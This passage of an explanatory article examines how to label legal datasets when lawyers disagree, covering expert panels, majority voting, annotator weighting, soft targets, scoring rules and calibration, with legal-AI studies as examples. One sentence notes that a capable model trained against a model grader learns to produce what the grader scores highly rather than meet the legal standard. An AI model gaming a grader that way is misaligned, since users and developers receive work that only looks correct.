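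These were students, most in their first semester, and practising lawyers may be better at setting preferences aside. Farnsworth and colleagues doubted this, having found no significant difference in earlier rounds between students at the start and the end of their first year. They also noted that in the Supreme Court's non-unanimous criminal cases, how often a justice votes for the government in constitutional cases correlates closely (0.94) with how often that justice does so in other cases. Policy preferences could explain this correlation, but so could consistent legal views about criminal procedure.

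The LSD case also shows why a developer who wants to know whether the law is unsettled shouldn't ask whether a statute is "ambiguous". Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge quoted by Litigation & Trial, pointed out that every judge on his court and every Supreme Court justice had considered the statute ambiguous. They disagreed about what to do next. Some used the surrounding provisions to estimate the meaning as best they could, while others looked to practical effects and to the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts in the defendant's favour. The Supreme Court settled the question for blotter paper in 1991 by holding that the paper counts, though the statute's wording is still as ambiguous as it was before.

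Easterbrook also noted that the students had not seen the surrounding provisions. The legal scholar William Eskridge objected that the survey repeatedly asked which reading was "better", a word that invites people to say what the law should be. Both objections apply to labeling forms. Lawyers need to see the whole by-law, and the question should be something like "which reading is correct under the law in force on this date?" instead of "which reading is better?"

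A developer also should not simply copy the question about ordinary readers. Lawyers are useful on a panel because they know about things like the transport act, which an ordinary reader has never seen. Farnsworth and colleagues conceded that they could not check whether the students were right about ordinary readers, and they came to regard the ordinary reader as an idealized figure, useful mainly for a thought experiment.

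A closer fit would be to ask, "Of 100 competent lawyers with these facts and sources, how many would say that the by-law covers the scooter?" Nobody in these surveys answered that question, and it may work less well. Farnsworth and colleagues speculated that people project their own wishes onto legislators and judges because they idealize them, and lawyers may idealize other lawyers too. A developer can check for this by also asking each lawyer whether scooters *should* be allowed in parks. If the answers predict the verdicts or the forecasts, preferences are probably affecting the labels. Question order made no difference in the 2011 survey, so the extra question is unlikely to distort the other answers.

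### Letting experts answer "unsettled"

A lawyer who thinks the by-law has no answer for the toy car needs a way to say so. The simplest form offers "yes", "no" and "unsettled", but each lawyer then has to decide how much doubt justifies the third answer. If the ten lawyers who are 60% sure of "yes" use "unsettled" only for even odds, all ten will vote "yes". If they use it whenever they are less than 90% sure, all ten will vote "unsettled", even though their opinion of the by-law is the same.

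Lawyers may also be reluctant to label a text ambiguous. Garner, in *Ambiguity in Law*, observes that judges constantly discuss ambiguity but rarely admit that the text in front of them is ambiguous. Unlike judges, annotators don't have to decide the case, but lawyers spend much of their training reading judges' opinions, and some may have picked up the habit.

In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023), four senior law students classified paragraphs from Supreme Court opinions as "formal" reasoning (applying rules mechanically), "grand" reasoning (considering a decision's social and economic effects) or neither. Annotators could mark a label "low confidence" if the type of reasoning was ambiguous. The team then discussed each marked paragraph and settled its label by majority vote. The training and test data contain only the final labels, so a model trained on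 this data can't learn which paragraphs were doubtful.

It was a good choice to add the mark to a label rather than replace the label, because this preserved both the verdict and the doubt. Unfortunately, the group vote then discarded the doubt. The annotators marked 11.2% of the "formal" paragraphs but only 1.7% of those with neither kind of reasoning, so the marks held information about where the categories were hard to apply.

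The annotators still marked far fewer paragraphs as "low confidence" than they probably disagreed about. They marked only 101 of the 2,748 paragraphs (3.7%), while their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63. Two annotators choosing at random among the three labels, in these proportions, would disagree on about 48% of paragraphs. An alpha of 0.63 means that the annotators disagreed 37% as often as that, or on roughly 18% of paragraphs, assuming that the team measured agreement on a similar mix. A "low confidence" option can't replace a second opinion, because an annotator who is sure of an answer has no reason to mark it, even when another annotator would disagree.

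The mark's name is also a problem for statutory cases, since a tax lawyer may have low confidence about a clear park by-law. A better form would require a verdict and a credence from everyone, then ask separately whether the law settles the case. A lawyer who answers "no" would give one of three reasons, which are missing facts, unfamiliarity with this area of law, or sources that leave the question open. If she chooses the last, she should write the best argument for each side, which also makes "unsettled" a less attractive way to finish quickly.

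### What a small panel can show

A panel's vote may differ from the vote of all competent lawyers. Let *p* be the share of them who would say "yes", and suppose that the panel is a random sample whose members answer independently. A uniform prior treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the vote. If seven members vote "yes" and three vote "no", the probability of that result is proportional to *p*⁷(1 − *p*)³, so after the vote *p* follows a Beta(8, 4) distribution. In general, *k* "yes" votes out of *n* give Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1), with a mean of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

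| "Yes" votes | Mean of *p* | Central 95% interval | Chance that most lawyers would say "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.93 | 31% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.71 | 0.36 to 0.96 | 11% |
| 7 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.39 to 0.89 | 11% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.05% |
| 35 of 50 | 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.81 | 0.2% |

The seven-to-three vote on the scooter is compatible with a narrow majority of the profession saying "no" or with nearly nine lawyers in ten saying "yes". The chance that most lawyers would vote the other way is 11%, the same as for a four-to-one vote, which has a proportionally larger majority but a smaller panel. Asking fifty lawyers instead of ten halves the width of the interval but costs five times as much. Even after a unanimous vote of ten, more than a quarter of the profession might disagree. This uncertainty also matters to a developer choosing an abstention threshold,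 because a small panel often can't show which side of the threshold a case is on.

Chance can also produce an apparent majority. If the profession is split evenly on the toy car, ten randomly chosen lawyers will divide seven to three or more unevenly about 34% of the time.

The table uses a uniform prior for convenience. If most cases in a dataset are as clear as the car, values of *p* near 0 and 1 are more likely from the start, and a unanimous vote is stronger evidence than the table shows. With a few hundred cases, the developer can estimate a more realistic prior from how the votes are distributed.

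It is riskier to assume that the experts' votes are independent. Ten lawyers from one firm may share a training manual or a senior partner's opinions. If sharing a firm gives any two votes a correlation of *r*, a panel of *n* lawyers from that firm is worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes. With *r* at 0.2, ten lawyers are worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6. Hiring ten more from the same firm raises that only to 20/4.8, or about 4.2, so it would be better to hire a few from elsewhere.

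With a fixed budget, a developer must also choose between more cases and larger panels. A thousand answers will cover 200 cases with five lawyers each, or 100 cases with ten. Smaller panels miss more disagreement. If 70% of lawyers would say "yes", five lawyers will be unanimous 17% of the time and ten lawyers only 3%. A developer can save money by starting with five lawyers and adding more whenever they split, but this misses disagreement in cases where the first five happened to agree.

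Credences can reveal doubt that a unanimous vote hides. In the example of the ten lawyers at 60%, asking any one of them for a credence would have shown that the scooter is harder than the car. But a single credence can't reveal a split between people who are all certain, so it is still necessary to ask several experts.

No panel size corrects a mistake that most lawyers share, such as overlooking the transport act.

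### Can a panel of models replace the lawyers?

Models are much cheaper to question than lawyers, so a developer could ask a panel of models about every case and treat their disagreement as a sign that the law is unsettled. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement this way, using five open-source models to judge whether chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules. The rules, such as a duty to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment", came from the list of principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude.

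The measure of disagreement was entropy, −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*), where *P*(*y*) is the share of the panel that gives verdict *y*. It is 0 when the panel is unanimous. With five judges and base-2 logarithms, it is 0.72 for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for three to two. For yes-or-no questions, entropy contains no more information than the vote share, and neither captures how confident each expert is. If ten lawyers all lean 60% to "yes" and vote that way, the entropy is 0.

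On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. He and colleagues then tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations, with and without instructions on how to interpret a rule. They adapted twelve such instructions from legal practice, including one to read narrowly, like a textualist, and one to read broadly, like a purposivist. The models generally disagreed most, or nearly most, without such an instruction.

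Telling interpreters which method to use helps produce consistent judgments, but it makes entropy a doubtful measure of whether a rule is settled. If a developer told all ten lawyers to read the by-law as textualists, they might well agree about the scooter, but purposivists would still have a case. He and colleagues treat entropy among reasonable interpreters as an approximation of a rule's ambiguity. For statutes, this works only if the models disagree for roughly the same reasons as competent lawyers, which an experiment with models judging chatbot rules can't establish.

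*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) gives more reason for doubt, using real legal disputes. It draws on 500 decisions in which a United States federal appeals court split, usually two judges to one. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. The researchers then asked three models each question 20 times, using settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible.

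A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. If the law's uncertainty were the main cause, the models should mostly have been unstable on the same questions. But the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected if their instability were unrelated. So some of the instability is shared, but most of it is specific to each model.

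A model giving the same answer every time is not good evidence that the law is settled. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of these cases, all of which had divided the judges. Asking one model 20 times is more like asking one lawyer 20 times than polling 20 lawyers.

The models also agreed with one another much more than with the courts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 favoured the party that had actually won in 54% and 53% of their answers, and Gemini 1.5 in only 46%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with each other 79% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had shared nothing but this slight tendency to match the court. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have been slanted toward one side, or that similar training may have given the models similar leanings. Giving a sample of the summaries to lawyers would help to distinguish between these explanations,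 because slanted summaries would make the lawyers lean the same way as the models.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may give more consistent answers. But consistency wouldn't make a panel of models a better guide to lawyers' disagreement, and might make it a worse one by hiding the doubt. A legal expert compared contradictory answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. Models could therefore draft the best case for each side, which lawyers would check before they vote.

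Disagreement among models might also help identify which cases to send to a larger panel. To test this, a developer could have ten lawyers vote on a few hundred randomly chosen cases and check how often the models agreed with one another on the cases that split the lawyers. If they often did, selecting cases this way would leave many contested ones labeled as settled.

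## Majority labels

A developer who wants one verdict per case needs a way to settle split votes. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed how the builders of text datasets combine several people's labels. Majority voting was the most common method they identified, used in 34% of the relevant publications. In another 14%, a skilled annotator settled the labels by hand, and 46% didn't clearly report the method used.

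### The case for a single verdict

Courts have to reach a verdict even when the law is doubtful, and Braun points out that much of their work is settling disagreements that arise partly from different interpretations. People who consult a model often need a decision too. The woman with the scooter must ride through the park or go around it, and an official must grant or refuse a benefit claim. If the model answers "unsettled", the choice goes back to someone who may have less information about the rule than the model has.

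A verdict is also easy to check, because a program only has to compare one word with the label. Checking an essay that sets out both sides requires a lawyer or a second model. Heydari and Leowald object to using such graders as a source of rewards because their scores are noisy and expensive, and because a capable model learns to produce what the grader scores highly instead of meeting the legal standard.

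One proposal is to reward a model for writing law that a program can verify. The model translates a statute into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for legislation. A small checker that contains no language model then tests whether the translation is well formed and satisfies constraints, such as that nobody can owe negative tax. A translation earns full marks if it is well formed and passes a set of tests, partial credit if it is well formed but fails the constraints, and nothing if it is malformed.

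Majority labels suit rules like the German ones on deadlines. A one-month period triggered by an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February, because February has no 31st. If that day falls on a weekend or public holiday, the period ends on the next working day. Competent lawyers will all get the same date, so recording a single verdict loses no information.

Heydari and Leowald think a lot of law is like this. They claim that "much legal practice is determinate" once a court has settled the facts and how closely they resemble those of decided cases. They expect precedents to make more of it determinate over time, but one of their examples shows that a precedent can settle less than it seems to. A United States appeals court relied on an earlier ruling about a construction platform to hold that a dredge was not a "vessel", and the Supreme Court reversed. Before the reversal, "not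 a vessel" would have looked like a well-supported label.

In the scooter case, the lawyers disagree about how closely a scooter resembles the vehicles in earlier rulings, which the claim takes as settled. The checker can prove that the by-law bans the scooter *if* it is a vehicle, but the language model has to supply the premise that it is one. Heydari and Leowald accept that their system can't verify such premises, that a translation may encode the wrong rule, and that they haven't yet compared the system with ordinary legal AI. Catala reports an error when two exceptions in a statute conflict, but that wouldn't reveal that "vehicle" is vague.

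The tests, which come from legal commentaries and worked examples, can also contain contested verdicts. If a commentator took a side on a disputed point, the reward will favor that side as strongly as a majority label would.

### When a majority is more reliable than one lawyer

The mathematical argument for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that they are right or wrong independently of one another. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the panel (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each lawyer is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of nine 73% and a majority of 101 about 98%.

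The theorem also requires that a correct answer exist before anybody votes. Dworkin would accept that the toy car case has one, but Hart would not. A developer could avoid this dispute by counting a future court ruling as the correct answer, but the ruling may depend on things that nobody can know yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even an unlimited number of voters can be wrong if all the available evidence leaves the answer open.

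The voters also have to be better than chance at the kind of case being labeled. A lawyer who is right about most by-laws may usually be wrong about misleading ones. If the answer depends on an obscure transport act and each lawyer has only a 30% chance of getting it right, a majority of nine lawyers will be right only 10% of the time.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops lawyers from copying one another, but their votes can still have common causes. Even lawyers from different firms learn from the same textbooks, use the same canons of construction and read the same sources. If a leading textbook is wrong, they are all more likely to be wrong. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence of this kind is present in many expert panels and arguably in every courtroom.

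Suppose the shared sources support the right answer in 80% of cases, and each lawyer is then right with probability 0.7. In the other 20% the sources are misleading, and each lawyer is right with probability 0.3. A lawyer is therefore right 62% of the time. If the votes were independent, the majority of a panel of 101 would be right more than 99% of the time. With shared sources, it can't do better than about 80%, because the majority is almost always wrong when the sources are misleading. The encyclopedia gives a general version of this result, in which a very large group is only as reliable as its shared evidence.

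To sort out disagreements before labeling, the organiser gives every lawyer the same sources. Each lawyer is then better informed, but their remaining mistakes are more likely to coincide. Sharing sources is usually still worthwhile, since a lawyer who has never seen the transport act adds little to the panel. But a nine-to-zero vote afterward is weaker evidence than the theorem would imply.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best voter. If a specialist in local government law is right 90% of the time and two generalists are each right 60% of the time, the majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time. The developer therefore has a reason to look for other ways to reach a single verdict.

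### Adjudicating, weighting and dropping cases

Alternatively, a senior lawyer can decide the disputed cases. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), which labeled types of argument in court decisions, gave every disagreement to an arbiter who specialised in legal argumentation. The arbiter consulted the guidelines and theories of legal argument, then chose one of the labels the annotators had proposed.

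Arbitration works well for slips and misread instructions. In a contested case, though, it makes one lawyer's reading the label, and an arbiter who must choose among the proposed labels can't answer "unsettled" unless an annotator already has. The same person usually decides all the disputes, so the model also learns that person's habits. If the arbiter reads by-laws literally, every disputed by-law in the dataset will get a literal reading. The third expert in the French Civil Code study, who answered "no" to 93% of the disputed pairs, may have had this effect. *Mining Legal Arguments* suggests that some of its annotators' disagreements may have arisen because legal theory is too imprecise to apply cleanly, which an arbiter can't fix. It also published every annotator's original labels, so later users can at least see which cases the arbiter decided.

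Another alternative is to give more weight to reliable annotators. Dawid and Skene published the best-known method in 1979. It assumes that each case has one true label and that each annotator has fixed error rates, such as the chance of answering "no" when the truth is "yes". The calculation starts from the majority labels and estimates each annotator's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each label, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In the example with the specialist and the two generalists, the method would choose the specialist's label even if both generalists disagreed with it.

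In a contested case, the problem is the assumption that there is one true label. Suppose the method has estimated, mostly from easy cases like the car, that each of the ten lawyers is right 90% of the time. Each "yes" then multiplies the odds of "yes" by nine, and each "no" divides them by nine. Starting from even odds, a seven-to-three vote for "yes" gives odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, a probability of 99.98%. The method treats the three dissents as mistakes, however good the dissenters' arguments were. If the same three lawyers keep defending a minority reading, it will also lower their estimated reliability and give their votes less weight in other cases. Klie and colleagues found only two publications that had used the method, although they cite evidence that such methods can produce better labels than majority voting.

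Developers can also drop the cases on which annotators disagree. Klie and colleagues found 29 publications that filtered their data by agreement, and they recommend finding out why annotators disagree before filtering, because it can make a dataset less varied. A model trained on the remaining cases is trained only on firm verdicts, so when a user asks about the toy car, it has to extrapolate from cases in which certainty was appropriate.

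Filtering also removes only some of the contested cases. Suppose 70% of competent lawyers would say "yes" to a case, and the developer keeps it only if three randomly chosen lawyers agree. All three will say "yes" with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and "no" with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. The developer will therefore keep the case 37% of the time, and if it is kept, its label will be "yes" 93% of the time. If the developer filters the test data in the same way, the test will contain few of the cases that the model is likely to get wrong.

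### What a model learns from majority labels

Suppose a dataset contains a thousand cases much like the scooter. In each, 70% of competent lawyers would say "yes", and a separate panel of three randomly chosen lawyers votes. All three say "yes" with probability 0.343, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority label is therefore "yes" with probability 0.784, which gives about 784 "yes" labels and 216 "no" labels. Standard training penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the recorded label, so a model that can't tell these cases apart does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.784.

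If a share *s* of lawyers would say "yes", the chance that a majority of a panel of odd size *m* says "yes" is the sum of C(*m*, *i*) *s*ⁱ(1 − *s*)ᵐ⁻ⁱ over every *i* greater than *m*/2, where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* lawyers from *m*. The table gives this chance for several panels.

| Share who would say "yes" | One lawyer | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 9 | Panel of 25 |
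|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.846 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Lawyers are split 70 to 30 in every column of the 0.7 row, yet the model's confidence rises from 70% to 98% as the developer hires more of them. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's theorem. If each lawyer has a 70% chance of finding the right answer, the majority of a panel of nine will be right 90% of the time. But if 30% of lawyers hold a defensible opposing view, the extra confidence only reflects the size of the panel.

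Adjudication can have the same effect. If two lawyers vote and a third decides when they disagree, and all three are drawn at random from a profession in which 70% would answer "yes", the label is "yes" with probability 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.7, or 0.784, the same as with a majority vote of three.

Adding lawyers only to doubtful cases has the perverse effect of making those cases look more certain than the original lawyers' majority label would have. Suppose a developer starts with five lawyers and adds four whenever they split. Five lawyers who agree are already a majority of nine, so the chance of the label "yes" in the scooter case is 0.901, the same as if all nine had voted from the start.

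Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove a more general result for a simple classifier. It recovers the labelers' true probabilities when trained on every individual vote, but approximately learns the chance that the majority is right when trained on majority votes. With majority votes, its log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no") grow roughly with the square root of the panel size, so quadrupling a large panel would double them. That would turn odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, or 75% confidence into 90%. In their experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, training on majority votes also produced worse calibration and more classification errors.

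Cheng and colleagues see practical value in majority labels when the developer has the wrong statistical model of how people label. Under the same theory, a method that uses every vote may then gain little accuracy from additional labelers, while a majority-vote method keeps getting better, though slowly, at locating the boundary between "yes" and "no". The theory assumes that all labelers draw this boundary in the same place. Lawyers with rival readings of a by-law do not, so the theory is only a rough guide to contested cases.

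The figures in the table also assume a new, independent panel for each case. If the same nine lawyers label all thousand scooter cases, they will probably vote the same way nearly every time, and the model will learn a probability close to 0 or 1. A large model that memorises individual labels can become just as confident.

### When one verdict is enough

A majority label works well when dissenting votes are mistakes. If 95% of lawyers would correctly tick "yes" for the car and the rest would tick "no" by mistake, a panel of nine gives the right label more than 99.99% of the time, and the model should be that confident. Majority labels also suit deadline calculations and similar tasks, where an expert can trace any disagreement to an error. They are a natural choice for forecasting a court that decides by majority, because the developer wants to predict how most of the judges will vote.

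A majority label may still be good enough for a contested case if the user needs only a verdict and understands that it could be wrong, but it misleads anyone who relies on the model's confidence. Testing against more majority labels won't reveal the problem. If panels of nine also labeled the test data, about 90% of the labels in cases like the scooter will be "yes", so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 90% in those cases will look well calibrated.

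The error can change whether a lawyer reviews an answer before the client gets it. Suppose a law firm has a lawyer review every answer below 80% confidence. A model trained on labels from panels of three is 78% confident about the scooter, so a lawyer reviews its answer. With panels of five, the model is 84% confident and the answer goes straight to the client.

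## Soft targets taken from the division of opinion

With majority labels, a model's confidence about the scooter depends on how many lawyers the developer hired. A soft target avoids this by using the vote share, such as 0.7 for a vote of seven to three. If 70% of competent lawyers would say "yes", the vote shares of random panels will average 0.7 across many such cases, whether the panels have three members or twenty-five. A larger panel makes each target less noisy but doesn't make the model more confident.

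### Training on the vote share

The usual loss for soft targets is cross-entropy. If a share *q* of the experts say "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability *p*, the loss is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

With a majority label, *q* is 1 or 0, so only one term of the loss remains, and the loss always falls as the model becomes more certain of that label. When *q* is 0.7, both terms remain, and the slope of the loss, (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Training therefore raises *p* when it is below 0.7 and lowers it when it is above.

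Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, split the same loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the experts' votes, which the model can't change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the vote shares and is zero only when they match. For the scooter, the entropy is 0.61 (using natural logarithms), so no model can have a lower average loss. A model that answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that answers 0.99 has a loss of 1.39.

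A developer can get the same result without using fractions as labels. Each time the scooter case comes up in training, a program picks one of the ten lawyers at random and uses that lawyer's verdict as an ordinary label. The loss is −ln *p* with probability 0.7 and −ln(1 − *p*) with probability 0.3, so its average is the formula above. Steging and Zbiegień enter each judge's vote separately, at a seventh of the normal weight, which gives the same average without randomness.

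The program has to draw a new lawyer each time a case comes up in training. If it draws once and reuses that verdict on every pass through the data, a large model can memorise the verdict and assign it a probability close to 1.

For a language model, *p* can be the probability that its next word is "yes". But the user normally sees only the word. If the software picks words at random according to their probabilities, seven users in ten read a flat "yes" about the scooter and three read "no". If it always picks the most likely word, every user reads "yes". To convey the doubt, the developer has to display the probability or train the model to write something like "about 70%".

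Cross-entropy on words is a poor way to train a model to write numbers, because it doesn't account for how far off a wrong number is. If the label is "70", then "69" and "10" count as equally wrong. A better loss would depend on the size of the error.

### Why the Brier score rewards reporting the share

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and an outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. Suppose that the outcome is the verdict of one lawyer drawn at random. With probability *q* the lawyer says "yes" and the model loses (1 − *p*)², and otherwise it loses *p*². The expected loss is

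*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term of the last expression depends on the model's output, and it is zero when that output equals the true share. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are proper, but the plain difference between the report and the outcome isn't, as the expected losses for the scooter show.

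| Reported probability of "yes" | Brier score | Plain difference | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

If a model is scored by the plain difference between its prediction and each lawyer's answer, it does best by claiming certainty, even when three lawyers in ten disagree. Squaring the difference removes that incentive because it penalizes large errors disproportionately. The Brier score, which uses the squared difference, treats predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 as equally bad because both are 0.2 away from the actual share of 0.7. Cross-entropy penalizes the overconfident 0.9 more, and its penalty for a wrong claim of certainty is infinite.

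The model can't reduce the second term, *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0 for the car, 0.21 for the scooter and 0.25 for the toy car. A score of 0.21 is therefore the best possible for the scooter but very poor for the car. Developers should not compare raw Brier scores between datasets that contain different proportions of contested cases.

The Brier score also penalizes the model that answers "yes, 73%" to all three park cases, even though that model is perfectly calibrated. Its average score is 0.196, while a model that reports each case's own share averages 0.153 (lower is better).

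The score rewards reporting the vote share because the outcome was a random lawyer's verdict, not because the share is the right answer to a legal question. If the outcome is the majority verdict instead, the best report for the scooter is 1.0. If it is a court's ruling, the best report is the probability of that ruling.

### Calibration to opinion and calibration to accuracy

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, distinguish confidence calibration, which measures whether a model is unsure when it is likely to be wrong, from human calibration, which measures whether it is unsure when people are unsure. They took human calibration from Baan and colleagues, who objected to measuring calibration only against the majority label.

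The share of lawyers who favor an answer can differ from how often courts adopt it. Suppose lawyers split 70 to 30 for "yes" on each of a hundred cases, and courts later rule "yes" in 85 of them. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 70% in every case matches the lawyers but is underconfident about the rulings by 15 percentage points. If the courts rule "yes" in only 50, the same model is overconfident by 20 points.

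Which kind of calibration is useful depends on the user. The woman with the scooter wants to know the chance that a magistrate would convict her, while a lawyer drafting an opinion may want to know how many colleagues would object. A model trained on vote shares should therefore output "about 70% of lawyers would read the by-law this way" and not "there is a 70% chance that this is illegal". A developer who wants to make the second claim needs to check it against a sample of later rulings.

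Disagreement among experts can still be a useful warning about accuracy. In the French Civil Code study, the best ensemble gave more wrong "yes" answers on pairs the first two annotators had disagreed about. Floro and colleagues found that neither the length of the texts nor the words they shared explained this. Every model they tested, including the ensemble, was also worse calibrated on the disputed pairs. A developer who keeps only the final labels can't tell which pairs were disputed.

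### An early test with judges' votes

Xu and colleagues collected the votes from about 11,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights to see whether a model could learn how divided the judges were. The data cover 17,604 pairs of a case and an article that the applicant said the state had violated. The judges split on about 7% of these pairs. A single judge dissented in roughly 60% of the split votes in seven-judge Chambers, so the most common soft targets for these votes were 6/7 and 1/7.

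The researchers used LegalBERT, a small language model first trained on legal text. Given the facts and the alleged violations, it predicted which violations the court had found. They trained one version on the court's verdicts and another on the vote shares, with three runs of each. They tested both on later cases, including 112 split pairs and 1,463 unanimous ones.

The distance in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's probability of a violation and the share of judges who found one. F1 combines the share of predicted violations that were right with the share of actual violations the model found, and a perfect score is 100. The last column shows the first version after temperature scaling, an adjustment the researchers made to its probabilities after training.

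| | Trained on verdicts | Trained on vote shares | Verdicts, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, split pairs | 41.03 | 40.72 | 28.28 |
| Distance, unanimous pairs | 25.10 | 24.70 | 37.23 |
| F1, split pairs | 53.67 | 46.21 | 53.67 |
| F1, unanimous pairs | 69.30 | 67.31 | 69.30 |
| Calibration error against verdicts, split pairs | 29.92 | 28.49 | 8.02 |

Training on vote shares barely moved the model toward the judges, and the 0.31-point improvement on split pairs is much smaller than the variation between runs. Three runs also can't establish how much of the apparently more serious fall in F1 was due to the labels, because each version's score varied by more than four points between runs.

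Results were better on the validation set, which contained 135 split pairs from slightly earlier cases. Training on vote shares reduced the distance there from 40.91 to 35.40 and raised F1 from 42.17 to 44.51. Xu and colleagues give two possible reasons for the difference. There were few split votes to learn from, and a question that divided the judges during the training period could have been settled by the time of the test cases. A soft target, like an "unsettled" label, therefore describes the law only at a particular date.

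The experiment was a weak test of soft targets. Only 960 of the 14,513 training pairs had split votes, so the two versions had identical labels for more than 93% of the data. Where the labels differed, it was often by just 0.14. A panel of lawyers labeling cases chosen for their difficulty would produce far more targets near the middle.

### Why temperature scaling looked better

Temperature scaling seems to beat soft targets easily on the split pairs. The method divides the model's log-odds by a number called the temperature, which the researchers chose using the validation set. A temperature above 1 moves every probability toward 50% without changing which answer is more likely, so F1 stays the same. The temperatures for the three runs were between 5.5 and 5.8. At 5.5, a probability of 99% becomes 70% and one of 90% becomes 60%.

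Scaling brings the model closer to split votes without giving it any information about which cases are contested. Suppose six of seven judges found a violation. If the model originally gave a violation a 99% probability, scaling increases its distance from the judges' vote slightly, from 13 to 16 points, but if it originally gave 1%, the distance falls from 85 to 56 points. The average distance fell because the model was often confidently wrong on split cases.

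In fact, a model that answered 50% every time would have done about as well. Its distance would be 36 points on a six-to-one vote, 21 on five to two and 7 on four to three. If 60% of the votes are six to one, the average must be between 24 and 30 points, compared with 28.28 for the scaled model. (This calculation covers only votes by seven judges, but most cases go to Chambers or smaller committees.)

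Scaling caused excessive hedging in the unanimous cases, where it increased the distance from 25.10 to 37.23. Because 93% of the test pairs were unanimous, the average distance over all cases also rose, from 26.23 to 36.60.

Xu and colleagues distrusted the result for a similar reason. They thought the temperature was too high and had made the model's answers too uniform, whereas the judges' votes cluster near the two ends because single dissents are common. Compared with the model trained on vote shares, the scaled model made fewer extreme errors but also matched the judges closely less often. A developer should therefore check settled and contested cases separately and look at the full range of answers, because a model can score well on the average over contested cases alone by hedging about everything.

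### Evidence from outside law

Studies in other fields report clearer benefits. Singh and colleagues compared soft targets with majority labels on three datasets, covering whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is and what an ambiguous picture shows. They trained small classifiers on top of fixed, pretrained models, using cross-entropy for both. Soft targets reduced the KL divergence between the classifiers' predictions and the annotators' votes on every dataset. They also raised accuracy on the sentence pairs from 51.8% to 55.3%, with no significant difference on the other two datasets.

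The paper gives an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but its results for the individual datasets are 32% for the pictures, 16% for politeness and 13% for the sentence pairs, which average about 20%. It also tests whether the models were less certain on items that divided people more. On the sentence pairs, the correlation more than doubled, from 0.13 to 0.28, but even the better model was a poor guide to which sentences were contested.

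Some of the benefit of soft targets may come simply from making a model less confident. Wu and colleagues compared soft labels built from annotators' confidence with label smoothing on COVID-19 texts. Label smoothing mixes every firm label with a small, equal probability for each possible answer, so it contains no information about which items divided the annotators. On articles debunking disinformation, both methods reduced calibration error from 0.190 to 0.096. On tweets, the annotators' confidence seemed to help, since soft labels reached 0.107 and smoothing only 0.167. Any test of soft targets for statutory cases should include smoothing as a baseline.

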